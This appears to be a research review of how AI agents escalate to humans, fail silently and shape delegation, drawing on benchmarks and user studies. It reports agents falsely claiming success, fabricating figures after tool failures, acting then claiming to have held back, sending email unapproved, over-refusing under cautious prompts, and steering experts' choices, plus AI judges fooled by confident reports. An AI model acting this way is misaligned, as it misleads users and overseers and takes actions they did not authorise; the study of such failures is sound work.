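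The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which exaggerates the harm from showing its guess. The gains and losses imply that showing the guess would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred cases (8.7 ÷ 13.8). Its actual accuracy on deferred photographs was 58%, so showing the guess would still have done slightly more harm than good. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. An agent that is nearly always right but still asks for approval should probably say what it plans to do.

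### What a handoff should carry

When an AI hands over a photograph, the person taking over can see everything the AI had, but most handoffs also depend on what happened earlier. For example, an airline employee who takes over from a chatbot needs to know what the traveller asked for and what the chatbot has already tried.

The escalation rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the earlier example, acting alone had an expected cost of $50 and asking a human had an expected cost of $20. Suppose the staff member receives no history and has to start again, which raises the cost of the interruption from $10 to $30 and the chance of human error from 2% to 6%. The expected cost of the handoff rises to $60, so it would be cheaper for the chatbot to act alone.

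A late handoff can lose the benefit even if the human receives the full history. If the chatbot keeps trying for an hour while the fare rises by $40, the total is again $60. The traveller may then conclude that asking for help doesn't work, although the only mistake was asking too late. Next time, she might demand a human from the start, even for changes the chatbot could make.

Bondi's results suggest that an agent should separate facts from guesses in what it passes on. A staff member can use a fact such as "The airline's site rejected two cards", but a guess such as "Her cards have probably expired" may stop him from noticing that the site is rejecting everyone's cards. The last of the five things the technical guide listed for a handoff was a suggested next step, which is also a guess, and it comes from an agent that has just got stuck. The default answer that the proposed protocol for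 people and agents attaches to an agent's question could influence users in the same way.

Leaving out all of the agent's suggestions would waste the good ones. As a compromise, the agent could first show the request, the actions taken and the reason for stopping, and keep its suggestion behind a button until the person has formed a view. Gu proposes a related safeguard at the start of a task, where the system shows how it has classified the task and lets the user correct it. The system would also log handoffs and repairs so that someone can later trace where a misunderstanding began. Gu checked how well the task types predict which model people prefer, but didn't test the procedure with users.

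## Tests of how often agents fail silently and when they ask

In most experiments with AI advisers, researchers controlled how often the adviser was wrong and when it expressed doubt. Other researchers have given agents test tasks and recorded what they did when something went wrong. None of these tests measured trust, and most had no human user. They can show how much an agent leaves its user to discover, and therefore how far the user should trust it when it reports no problems. How often agents fail silently or ask for help varies so much with the model, the prompt and the task that no single figure describes agents in general.

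### Comparing the agent's report with the result

To detect a silent failure, a researcher needs a record of the outcome that doesn't come from the agent. Tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, uses a database as this record. If a simulated customer asks for a $245 refund, for example, a program compares the database's final contents with what the designers specified it should contain if the agent handled the request correctly. The agent's closing message shows whether the customer knows the outcome.

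| | Agent says the refund has gone through | Agent says it can't issue the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Database shows the refund | Success | Mistaken report of failure |
| Database shows no refund | False success | Honest failure |

Advani applied this method to 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts, on the assumption that every successful run ended with a message that the task was done.

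| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | "Done" messages that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column matters most to a user. If the traveller's agent behaved like these airline agents, about one in nine of its confirmations would be false. At the rate in the telecom tasks, about one in 240 would be. The simulated telecom customer could independently check the system's state, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one such domain and it produced 15 false successes.

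False success also varied by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In the reasoning it writes out before answering, Qwen often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

The highest overall rate came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret their wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, such as GPT-4o, were also much older than those in the tau2-bench runs.

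On AppWorld's easiest tasks, 88% of failures were false successes, compared with 70% on the hardest. Users probably check easy tasks least, so they would be less likely to notice these false successes. But these are percentages of failures, so an agent that rarely fails would rarely mislead its user this way, even if most of its failures were false successes.

### Why AI judges miss false success

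Companies that run agents often have a second language model read the record of each run and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several prompts. The best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 means guessing. This is the same kind of discrimination score that Steyvers and colleagues used. Giving judges the full task specification, which even the agent didn't have, didn't raise the best score.

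The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges consistently rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed, although the agent had failed in both groups. A company that rewarded agents according to such judgements could train them to hide their failures.

AppWorld's agents wrote no closing message, and the judges saw only the sequence of requests each agent had sent to the apps. The judges still did little better than guessing, with a best score of 0.54, because they took long, complicated sequences as evidence of success. Whether the agent had changed anything was a better clue. Many false successes came from agents that read data repeatedly and then declared the task finished, while agents that failed honestly had often tried the same change several times.

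Simple statistical detectors, trained on labelled runs, learned such clues from word patterns or sequences of requests and scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If staff could review only 10% of the tau2-bench runs, the detector's choices would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. But half of the detector's flags would be false alarms. Detectors trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa, scoring below 0.7. These detectors can help staff decide which runs to review, but the direct way to confirm the refund is still to check the database.

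### When a tool returns bad data

Many silent failures begin when a tool doesn't deliver what the agent needs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by using a tool. Every tool returned something unusable. For example, a model looking up an account balance might receive "#Zx!!", marked as a successful result.

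The researchers counted two kinds of answer as dishonest. In a fabrication, the model made up a balance or presented the garbled characters as the balance. In an unfaithful refusal, it withheld the balance but invented a reason, such as not being allowed to see accounts. On the 688 questions where the tool was supposed to provide the requested information, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly 10.2% of the time with a neutral prompt and 14.1% when told to base its answer on the tool's result. The rate was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents.

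Only one of the 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be wrong, so a user could not have relied on this model's tone to tell which answers to check.

The model's dishonesty depended most on whether the tool reported its failure. With the prompt about using the tool's result, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but blacked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

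A short added instruction reduced the overall dishonesty rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. It listed the results that counted as failures and required the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The instruction helped less with the standard prompts of three agent toolkits, where dishonesty fell by a factor of two to five. Every question in the benchmark involved a failed tool, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject good data.

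*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. The researchers made a chosen tool fail, and the agents could sometimes work around the failure. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents reached the right answer 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong one 6% to 26% of the time. In the remaining runs, they reported that they couldn't get the answer or gave none.

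Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial data, doing so in 38% of those runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The true total was $48,750. When the system denied agents permission to read a file, they fabricated answers in 15% of runs and failed honestly in 78%.

Agents that retried a visibly failing request three or more times fabricated answers in only 7% of runs, and most of the agents that fabricated had retried at most once. Fabrication usually happens through what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and builds its answer on it. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This suggests that reasoning helps, and it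 is better evidence than Qwen's record on tau2-bench because it compares the same agents with and without reasoning. Qwen's record does show that reasoning doesn't always prevent false claims.

The two studies seem to disagree about failures that tools report, since agents in the second study sometimes fabricated after a plain denial. The choice of model probably explains part of this difference. In a further test that varied only the content of the tool's reply, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. The results for cut-off data differ in the other direction. Gemini was dishonest only 3.5% of the time when a reply stopped before the requested value, because the value was plainly missing, whereas a sales table cut in half can still look complete.

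This also limits how much an instruction to be honest can achieve. When Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't fall for partial data. In those cases the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing, so the instruction didn't prompt them to report it.

The researchers also tested a monitor, in which a stronger model watched the run and a program checked the final answer against the tools' output. The monitor reduced fabrication to 10.8% and increased correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It had little effect on partial data, because $32,000 was the sum of the rows the agent had received. An early version that only asked the stronger model whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

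### Reporting a figure after a warning

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* that agents' failure to notice bad data is only part of the problem, because telling an agent that its data is suspect often doesn't solve it. They studied online services that ignore part of a request and return a plausible but wrong result. Of 15 public research databases, 11 did this after at least one ordinary mistake, such as a misnamed search filter. One returned a count 691 times too large.

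Adding up search counts can reveal that a service ignored a filter. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. Searches for liver samples and for all other samples should return 30 and 90, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the organ filter, both searches return 120, and the sum is 240. The researchers set up the agent's harness, the software that runs its tool calls, to make this check automatically.

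Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When the harness warned them that the count had failed a check, they still reported a wrong one in 70.1%. In a related test, a second model saw the results of the check and advised the agent. The agent reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs that the second model flagged.

The agents did respond to the warnings by stating much lower confidence, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the user would have had some notice. Many agents seem to treat a number as required. Wrong answers fell sharply when the prompt also allowed the agent to say that the count couldn't be determined, although the effect varied greatly between models.

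| Wrong answers under silent faults | No check | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Harness withholds the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most easily fooled without a check and the most responsive to a warning. The same warning did not help Luna. A developer who tested a safeguard on one model could therefore be badly wrong about its effect on another, even within the same family.

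Withholding the count worked for every model because the result no longer depended on how the model responded to the warning. It made silent failures visible but seldom produced the right answer. With the check, the open models gave correct counts in 2.4% of faulty runs, down from 16.4% without it, and mostly answered that they couldn't determine the count. The harness also missed faults that kept the arithmetic consistent. On six new kinds of fault, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

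Instructions that make models more cautious can also make them worse at tasks where nothing is wrong. When told to run the check themselves, the three GPT-5.6 models almost stopped giving wrong counts, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues think the models mostly refused to answer, which a user would see as constant over-escalation.

### Damage in long delegated work

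In those tests, a failure left one wrong answer, but an agent that edits the same document repeatedly can carry an early error through all its later work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Each test consisted of an edit and its reverse. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original accounts, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. They repeated this with different edits until the model had carried out 20 instructions.

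By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had degraded 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. But 17 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code made their results slightly worse.

Most of the damage came from a few large errors. In 86% of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs, the document lost fewer than ten points on the 100-point similarity score after the first edit and its reverse. About 42% of these documents later suffered a loss of ten points or more. A user who checked the first result carefully and then stopped checking would have missed these later losses, which is the first-failure effect from the research on complacency.

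Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later comment by the researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set of tools. It says commercial products can reduce the damage with extra checks, but gives no figures for them. The score is based only on comparing the documents, so it counts damage whether or not the model mentioned it.

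### Failures that automated checks miss

Tests with planted faults can't show how long a silent failure lasts in ordinary use or who finds it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated checks showed no problem. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. Someone reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, often after a vague impression that, for example, a summary looked shallow.

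In one case, a malformed character caused a series of errors, and the error messages ended up in a language model's input in place of notes. The model turned them into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine report. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a failing backup. The diagnostic tools also lacked permission to look at the disk, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

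The study covers a single system, and Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so it can't show that people generally detect failures better than software does. The 70% is also approximate and excludes any failures that nobody noticed. Wu had built the assistant and set aside half an hour a week to look for faults in its output, which few users would do.

Automated checks can stop a known failure from returning, but someone has to discover it first. Wu later reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, while the checks added afterwards would block at least half of a repeat in 13.

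Coding agents can leave a similar gap. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code with security risks. In 170 of them, the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. One agent limited the length of a user's input but kept the command that let an attacker run code through that input. AI reviewers within the agent systems didn't stop the confirmed failures, and a user who can't read code would have had only the passing tests to judge the code by. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

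### Asking, abstaining and going ahead

Because an agent could avoid every silent failure by refusing every task, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents act when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version, the agent has what it needs and should act. In the other, a missing instruction, a contradiction, a broken tool or a similar problem means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score more than 25%.

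The researchers tested 17 models. The table shows the highest-scoring model and the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in the test.

| Model | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% |
| Average of all 17 | 45.7% |

Gemini and Claude had almost the same score but different strengths. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back in 65.4% of those it shouldn't. Claude acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%, and was the only model better at holding back than at acting. A user would probably find Gemini more useful at first, and might discover only later that it had more often acted when it shouldn't have.

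When the agents should have held back, they did so and explained themselves in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled before finding out that they couldn't rebook, so even an honest explanation came too late to help.

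The escalation rule implies that an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. But these agents were no more likely to hold back when a task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, than when it required only a report. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back happened after a tool had already shown the agent what was wrong. The agents that reported a count despite receiving a warning about it behaved similarly.

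Refusing and asking both counted as correct, so this test doesn't show whether an agent asks good questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents tasks with missing or ambiguous information and scores their questions as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of questions that concern a real obstacle and R is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. Suppose a task has four obstacles. An agent that covers them all with 20 questions has a P of 0.2 and an R of 1, and scores 0.33. One that asks a single good question scores 0.40, and one that covers all four with five questions scores 0.89. Unlike the escalation rule, the formula ignores the stakes, so an obstacle that could cost $5 counts as much as one that could cost $5,000.

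Every leading model did far worse when it had to decide whether to ask than when it had full information from the start. Some failed to detect that anything was missing, some detected their uncertainty but still made errors, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. A mid-sized model trained with rewards for a higher score asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software engineering and database queries.

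Agents also have trouble telling which missing facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), agents planned tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, with some of the information missing or out of date. By asking questions, they uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that would not.

This benchmark also compared simulated users with 19 real people. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Many tests of agents, including tau2-bench, use simulated users, so they may overestimate how much an agent gains by asking. A real user may not realise which detail the agent needs.

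## Experiments in which people delegate to AI agents

Most tests of silent failure involve no human user. A smaller group of experiments gives people a working agent and records how they supervise it, judge its work and decide what to delegate. Several of them test whether people who have the chance to stop an agent's mistake will usually do so, which is an assumption behind most escalation.

### Approving a plan that looks right

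In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out one step at a time. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

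Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step even though the agent could take only one action per step. The table shows how many people trusted each plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it, and how often the task ended correctly. The trust figures were calculated from the paper's calibration scores.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no user control | Correct result, control over plan and actions |
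|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones, and more of them trusted the flawed repair plan than the correct plan for Japan. On average, their trust matched the quality of the plan half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan without reading it.

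This measure is a little unfair to participants because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The flawed credit card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time. When the agent worked alone, the correct plan for Japan almost never led to the right result, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reader could not have foreseen that from the plan, so approving a plan is a poor substitute for checking the result.

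People were somewhat better at judging results than plans. Among those with no control over the currency task, 89% trusted the plan, while 52% still trusted the execution even though the agent had left out one of the two transactions.

Letting people intervene had mixed effects. Editing plans fixed a few of the currency tasks but made already correct plans worse on average, and people who could edit were less likely to end up with the right alarms. Checking each action raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from about 5% to 23%. Neither kind of control significantly changed people's trust ratings or improved their calibration overall. Both made the work more demanding and left people less confident. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

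The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and a current agent would make fewer of these mistakes. Users might not be any better at catching them, since they have even less reason to check a tidy plan when flaws are rare. The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from that of a risky task.

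### When the agent favours an answer

When an agent asks a user to approve a plan, it gives her one option. Asking her to choose between two should give her more freedom, but she may still choose whichever one the agent seems to favour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether experts who work with an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

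*Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reports that 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect used a coding agent to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative, which wanted to know whether to expand or end an advice service for its members. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*, a blog post on the trial).

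For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but some would have chosen it anyway. A person who ignored the agent would still match its choice half the time, as they would a coin flip. Since 14 of every 100 decisions went against the agent, about 14 others probably matched its choice by coincidence. That leaves roughly 72 that the agent determined, which matches the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated.

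The participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A company that relied on such accounts to confirm that a human had made the decision would usually not learn that the agent had influenced it.

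Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. An analyst who finds her agent reliable on technical matters has some reason to follow it on matters of judgement too. But thousands of analysts who follow the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

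The trial implies that when an agent escalates a decision to a human, it can still determine the outcome by how it presents the options. Suppose the traveller's agent writes, "This change cancels your return flight, but one-way fares home are cheap. Shall I go ahead?" She has the final say, but the wording makes it much easier to say yes. If the agent listed the cost of each option without giving its opinion, she would have to weigh them herself.

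The escalation rule assumes that the human judges independently. Suppose instead that a share s of her answers simply follow the agent's preference, and that she decides the rest by herself. Her overall chance of error then becomes sp + (1 − s)q, and the agent should ask only when

(1 − s)(p − q)L > c

In the earlier example, the agent had a 10% chance of error (p) and the user had a 2% chance (q). An error cost $500 (L) and an interruption cost $10 (c), so asking the user saved $30 on average. If s is 0.72, asking saves only $1.20 on average. This illustration probably exaggerates the problem, since people are likely to resist the agent more often when its preferred option is clearly worse.

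The agent's influence on early decisions may also matter more than its final recommendation. A coin flip also determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had no significant effect on what participants recommended (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of participants' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that seeks approval only for its conclusion may therefore have already influenced the user's decision.

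IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest two remedies. The agent could present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough by itself, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

### Finished work with a hidden error

Users may not notice when an answer is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants, who included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company.

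The data didn't record which employees had left, as the written instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute measure of leaving. If they delegated this to the agent, it tended to define leavers using the same information it later used to predict them. It might, for example, label employees with few meetings as leavers and then use low meeting counts to predict who leaves. Such a model appears more than 90% accurate but can't help identify who actually leaves.

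Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this circular error. None of the 11 people noticed, although the researchers classed four of them as experts based on their data-science experience. The failure was silent even though the users had the work in front of them. Two people who read the agent's output closely still got low validity scores, and one said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Showing users everything the agent did doesn't alert them to a problem they can't recognise.

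Asking the agents to check their work didn't help either. One participant had several agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the result included everything the instructions required. Both participants handed in complete work that still contained the error. A short message from the agent saying it had invented the outcome it was predicting might have been more useful than either check.

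People who left more decisions to the agent completed more of the task but understood less of what they had made. Participants with low understanding scores completed 76% of the required work on average, compared with 30% for those with high scores. According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Work by participants with high understanding scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

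Participants who trusted AI more at the outset were more confident in their finished work, but their work was no better. An employer who asked them how well the agent had done would have learned more about their prior attitudes than about the model they had built. The study was small. Its time limit was also tight, whereas the original hiring task allowed several days, so some participants might have found the error with another hour.

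### Delegation regret

Users can also be unhappy with an agent that does its job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students did five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task, in the order students did them | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
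|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, which it sent without showing them first. They trusted it with the submission check about as much as with the low-stakes tasks, although Pochampally and colleagues had expected the check to have the highest stakes. Students could look at the file the agent chose before submitting anything, whereas an email reaches someone else and can't be taken back.

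The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that a user wishes the agent had not acted without her permission, even if she thinks it acted competently. One student said that the agent "did a good job" with the email but that sending it unchecked was risky. Another admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Taken literally, the instruction gave the agent no reason to ask. These users seem to have understood an instruction to send the email as permission to prepare it and leave the final step to them.

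All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of the task. The study inferred regret from comments that accompanied good ratings instead of measuring it directly. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect the email's quality. The submission check differed from the email in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether visibility, irreversibility or something else mattered most.

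A milder version of this problem appeared in the scheduling task. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. The agent needed to ask before sending the email, but asking before saving the file would probably have been excessive, because the schedule was useful and the file did no harm. Mentioning the file in its closing message would have dealt with the complaint.

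Under the escalation rule, the only benefit of asking for approval is preventing errors, and people who review an agent's plans often miss them. Delegation regret gives agents another reason to ask. Previewing the email could spare the student regret even if she approved it unchanged, because she would have authorised it. That benefit may shrink if users begin to approve requests automatically, as Anthropic suspects users of its coding agent do.

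The students' loss of trust seems to have been specific to the task. Immediately after the email, they used the agent to compare internship offers and gave it their highest trust rating of the session. At the end, nine said they would use such an agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. Nobody in the study used an agent that asked before sending, so it is unclear how much the unapproved email affected these answers. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order and was told to use the agent for each.

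### What people do themselves and what they hand over

In the OpenClaw study, students could say how much control they wanted but couldn't choose to write the email themselves. Dizon and colleagues let people choose to do the work themselves in an experiment with a web application. One group had only the normal pages and buttons. A second group could also use an AI assistant whenever they liked. They told a third group to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

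| | No assistant | Optional assistant | Told to use the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per task | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened per task | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Time per task | 48 s | 52 s | 47 s |

The assistant reduced the number of clicks but did not save significant time. People in the two groups with an assistant averaged fewer than 0.4 exchanges with it per task, so they probably did most tasks by hand. Even some people who were told to rely on it used it rarely or never. This suggests that a company can't get all its users to delegate simply by recommending delegation or making it the default.

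The students used the assistant about as often for deletions as for safer operations, so the researchers advise designers not to rely on users to avoid risky delegation, and to build previews, confirmations and undo functions into the agent's side of the application. The advice is sensible, but counting exchanges is a crude way to measure delegation. If a student asks the assistant to delete a post and then has to clarify which one, the count goes up even though she has delegated only one task.

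After a successful action, the application usually opened the page where the user could see the change, which most agents don't do. A student who asked the assistant to edit a profile then saw the edited profile, without having to decide whether to check. This would make many false reports of success easy to spot, and it may have made people more comfortable delegating deletions. The experiment didn't test this, because both groups with an assistant had the feature.

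These students may have delegated more freely than people say they would with real tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, who often wanted an agent to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say.

People can also misreport how involved they are. Ma and colleagues asked their 20 participants how much they usually leave to an agent, then used the same five-point scale to rate how much each left to it during the task. Of the 12 people with less data-science experience, seven were less involved than they had said and none were more involved. One designer expected to lead the work but sent the agent only two messages all session. Participants had answered about their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. But only four of the 20 changed their answer afterwards, which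 suggests that most didn't notice the gap.

### Does reporting a failure change later delegation?

None of these experiments randomly varied whether an agent reported a failure and then measured what people delegated to it next. He and colleagues varied how much control people had, Herdagdelen and colleagues varied which option the agent favoured, and the OpenClaw study gave everyone the same agent. These experiments show that people often miss errors and dislike some unapproved actions, but they do not show whether an honest report of failure makes people delegate more or less afterwards.

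The experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues varied whether a robot admitted its mistakes, which is the first half of the necessary design. But participants could see the mistakes for themselves, and they could not give the robot more or less to do afterwards.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), each participant compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. For new tasks, participants then picked which advisers they would ask for an opinion, which they would let write a message for them to check, and which they would let act alone. They could also pick none. These choices measure delegation in more detail than a trust score. Researchers could offer the same choices after an agent had failed, ideally with real money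 at stake.

A suitable experiment would need at least four groups. In the first, the agent would fail at a task and report it immediately. In the second and third, it would fail but report success, and users would find out during the study in the second group and only after it ended in the third. In the fourth, the agent would succeed. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much more users trust and delegate to an agent in the short run when it hides a failure. Comparing the first and second would show how much less they do so when they find out.

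The user would have to lose the same amount of money in the first two groups. Otherwise, a larger drop in delegation after the hidden failure might be a reaction to the extra loss, since a traveller who learns at the airport that she has no seat is worse off than one who learns the day before. The researchers should also record how much each person delegates before the failure. People differed so much in the web application experiment that their differences could easily hide a modest effect of the agent's honesty in a small study.

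## Usage records from deployed agents

Experiments with agents usually last about an hour, but people decide over months how much to delegate. Companies that run agents can observe some of those decisions, because their systems log when a user approves an action, interrupts the agent or changes its permissions. Most published records concern coding agents, and most come from the companies that sell the agents.

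### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also stopped the agent while it was working more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

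People can both leave the agent alone more and interrupt it more, because auto-approve changes how they intervene. A user who approves each action can block a bad one by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

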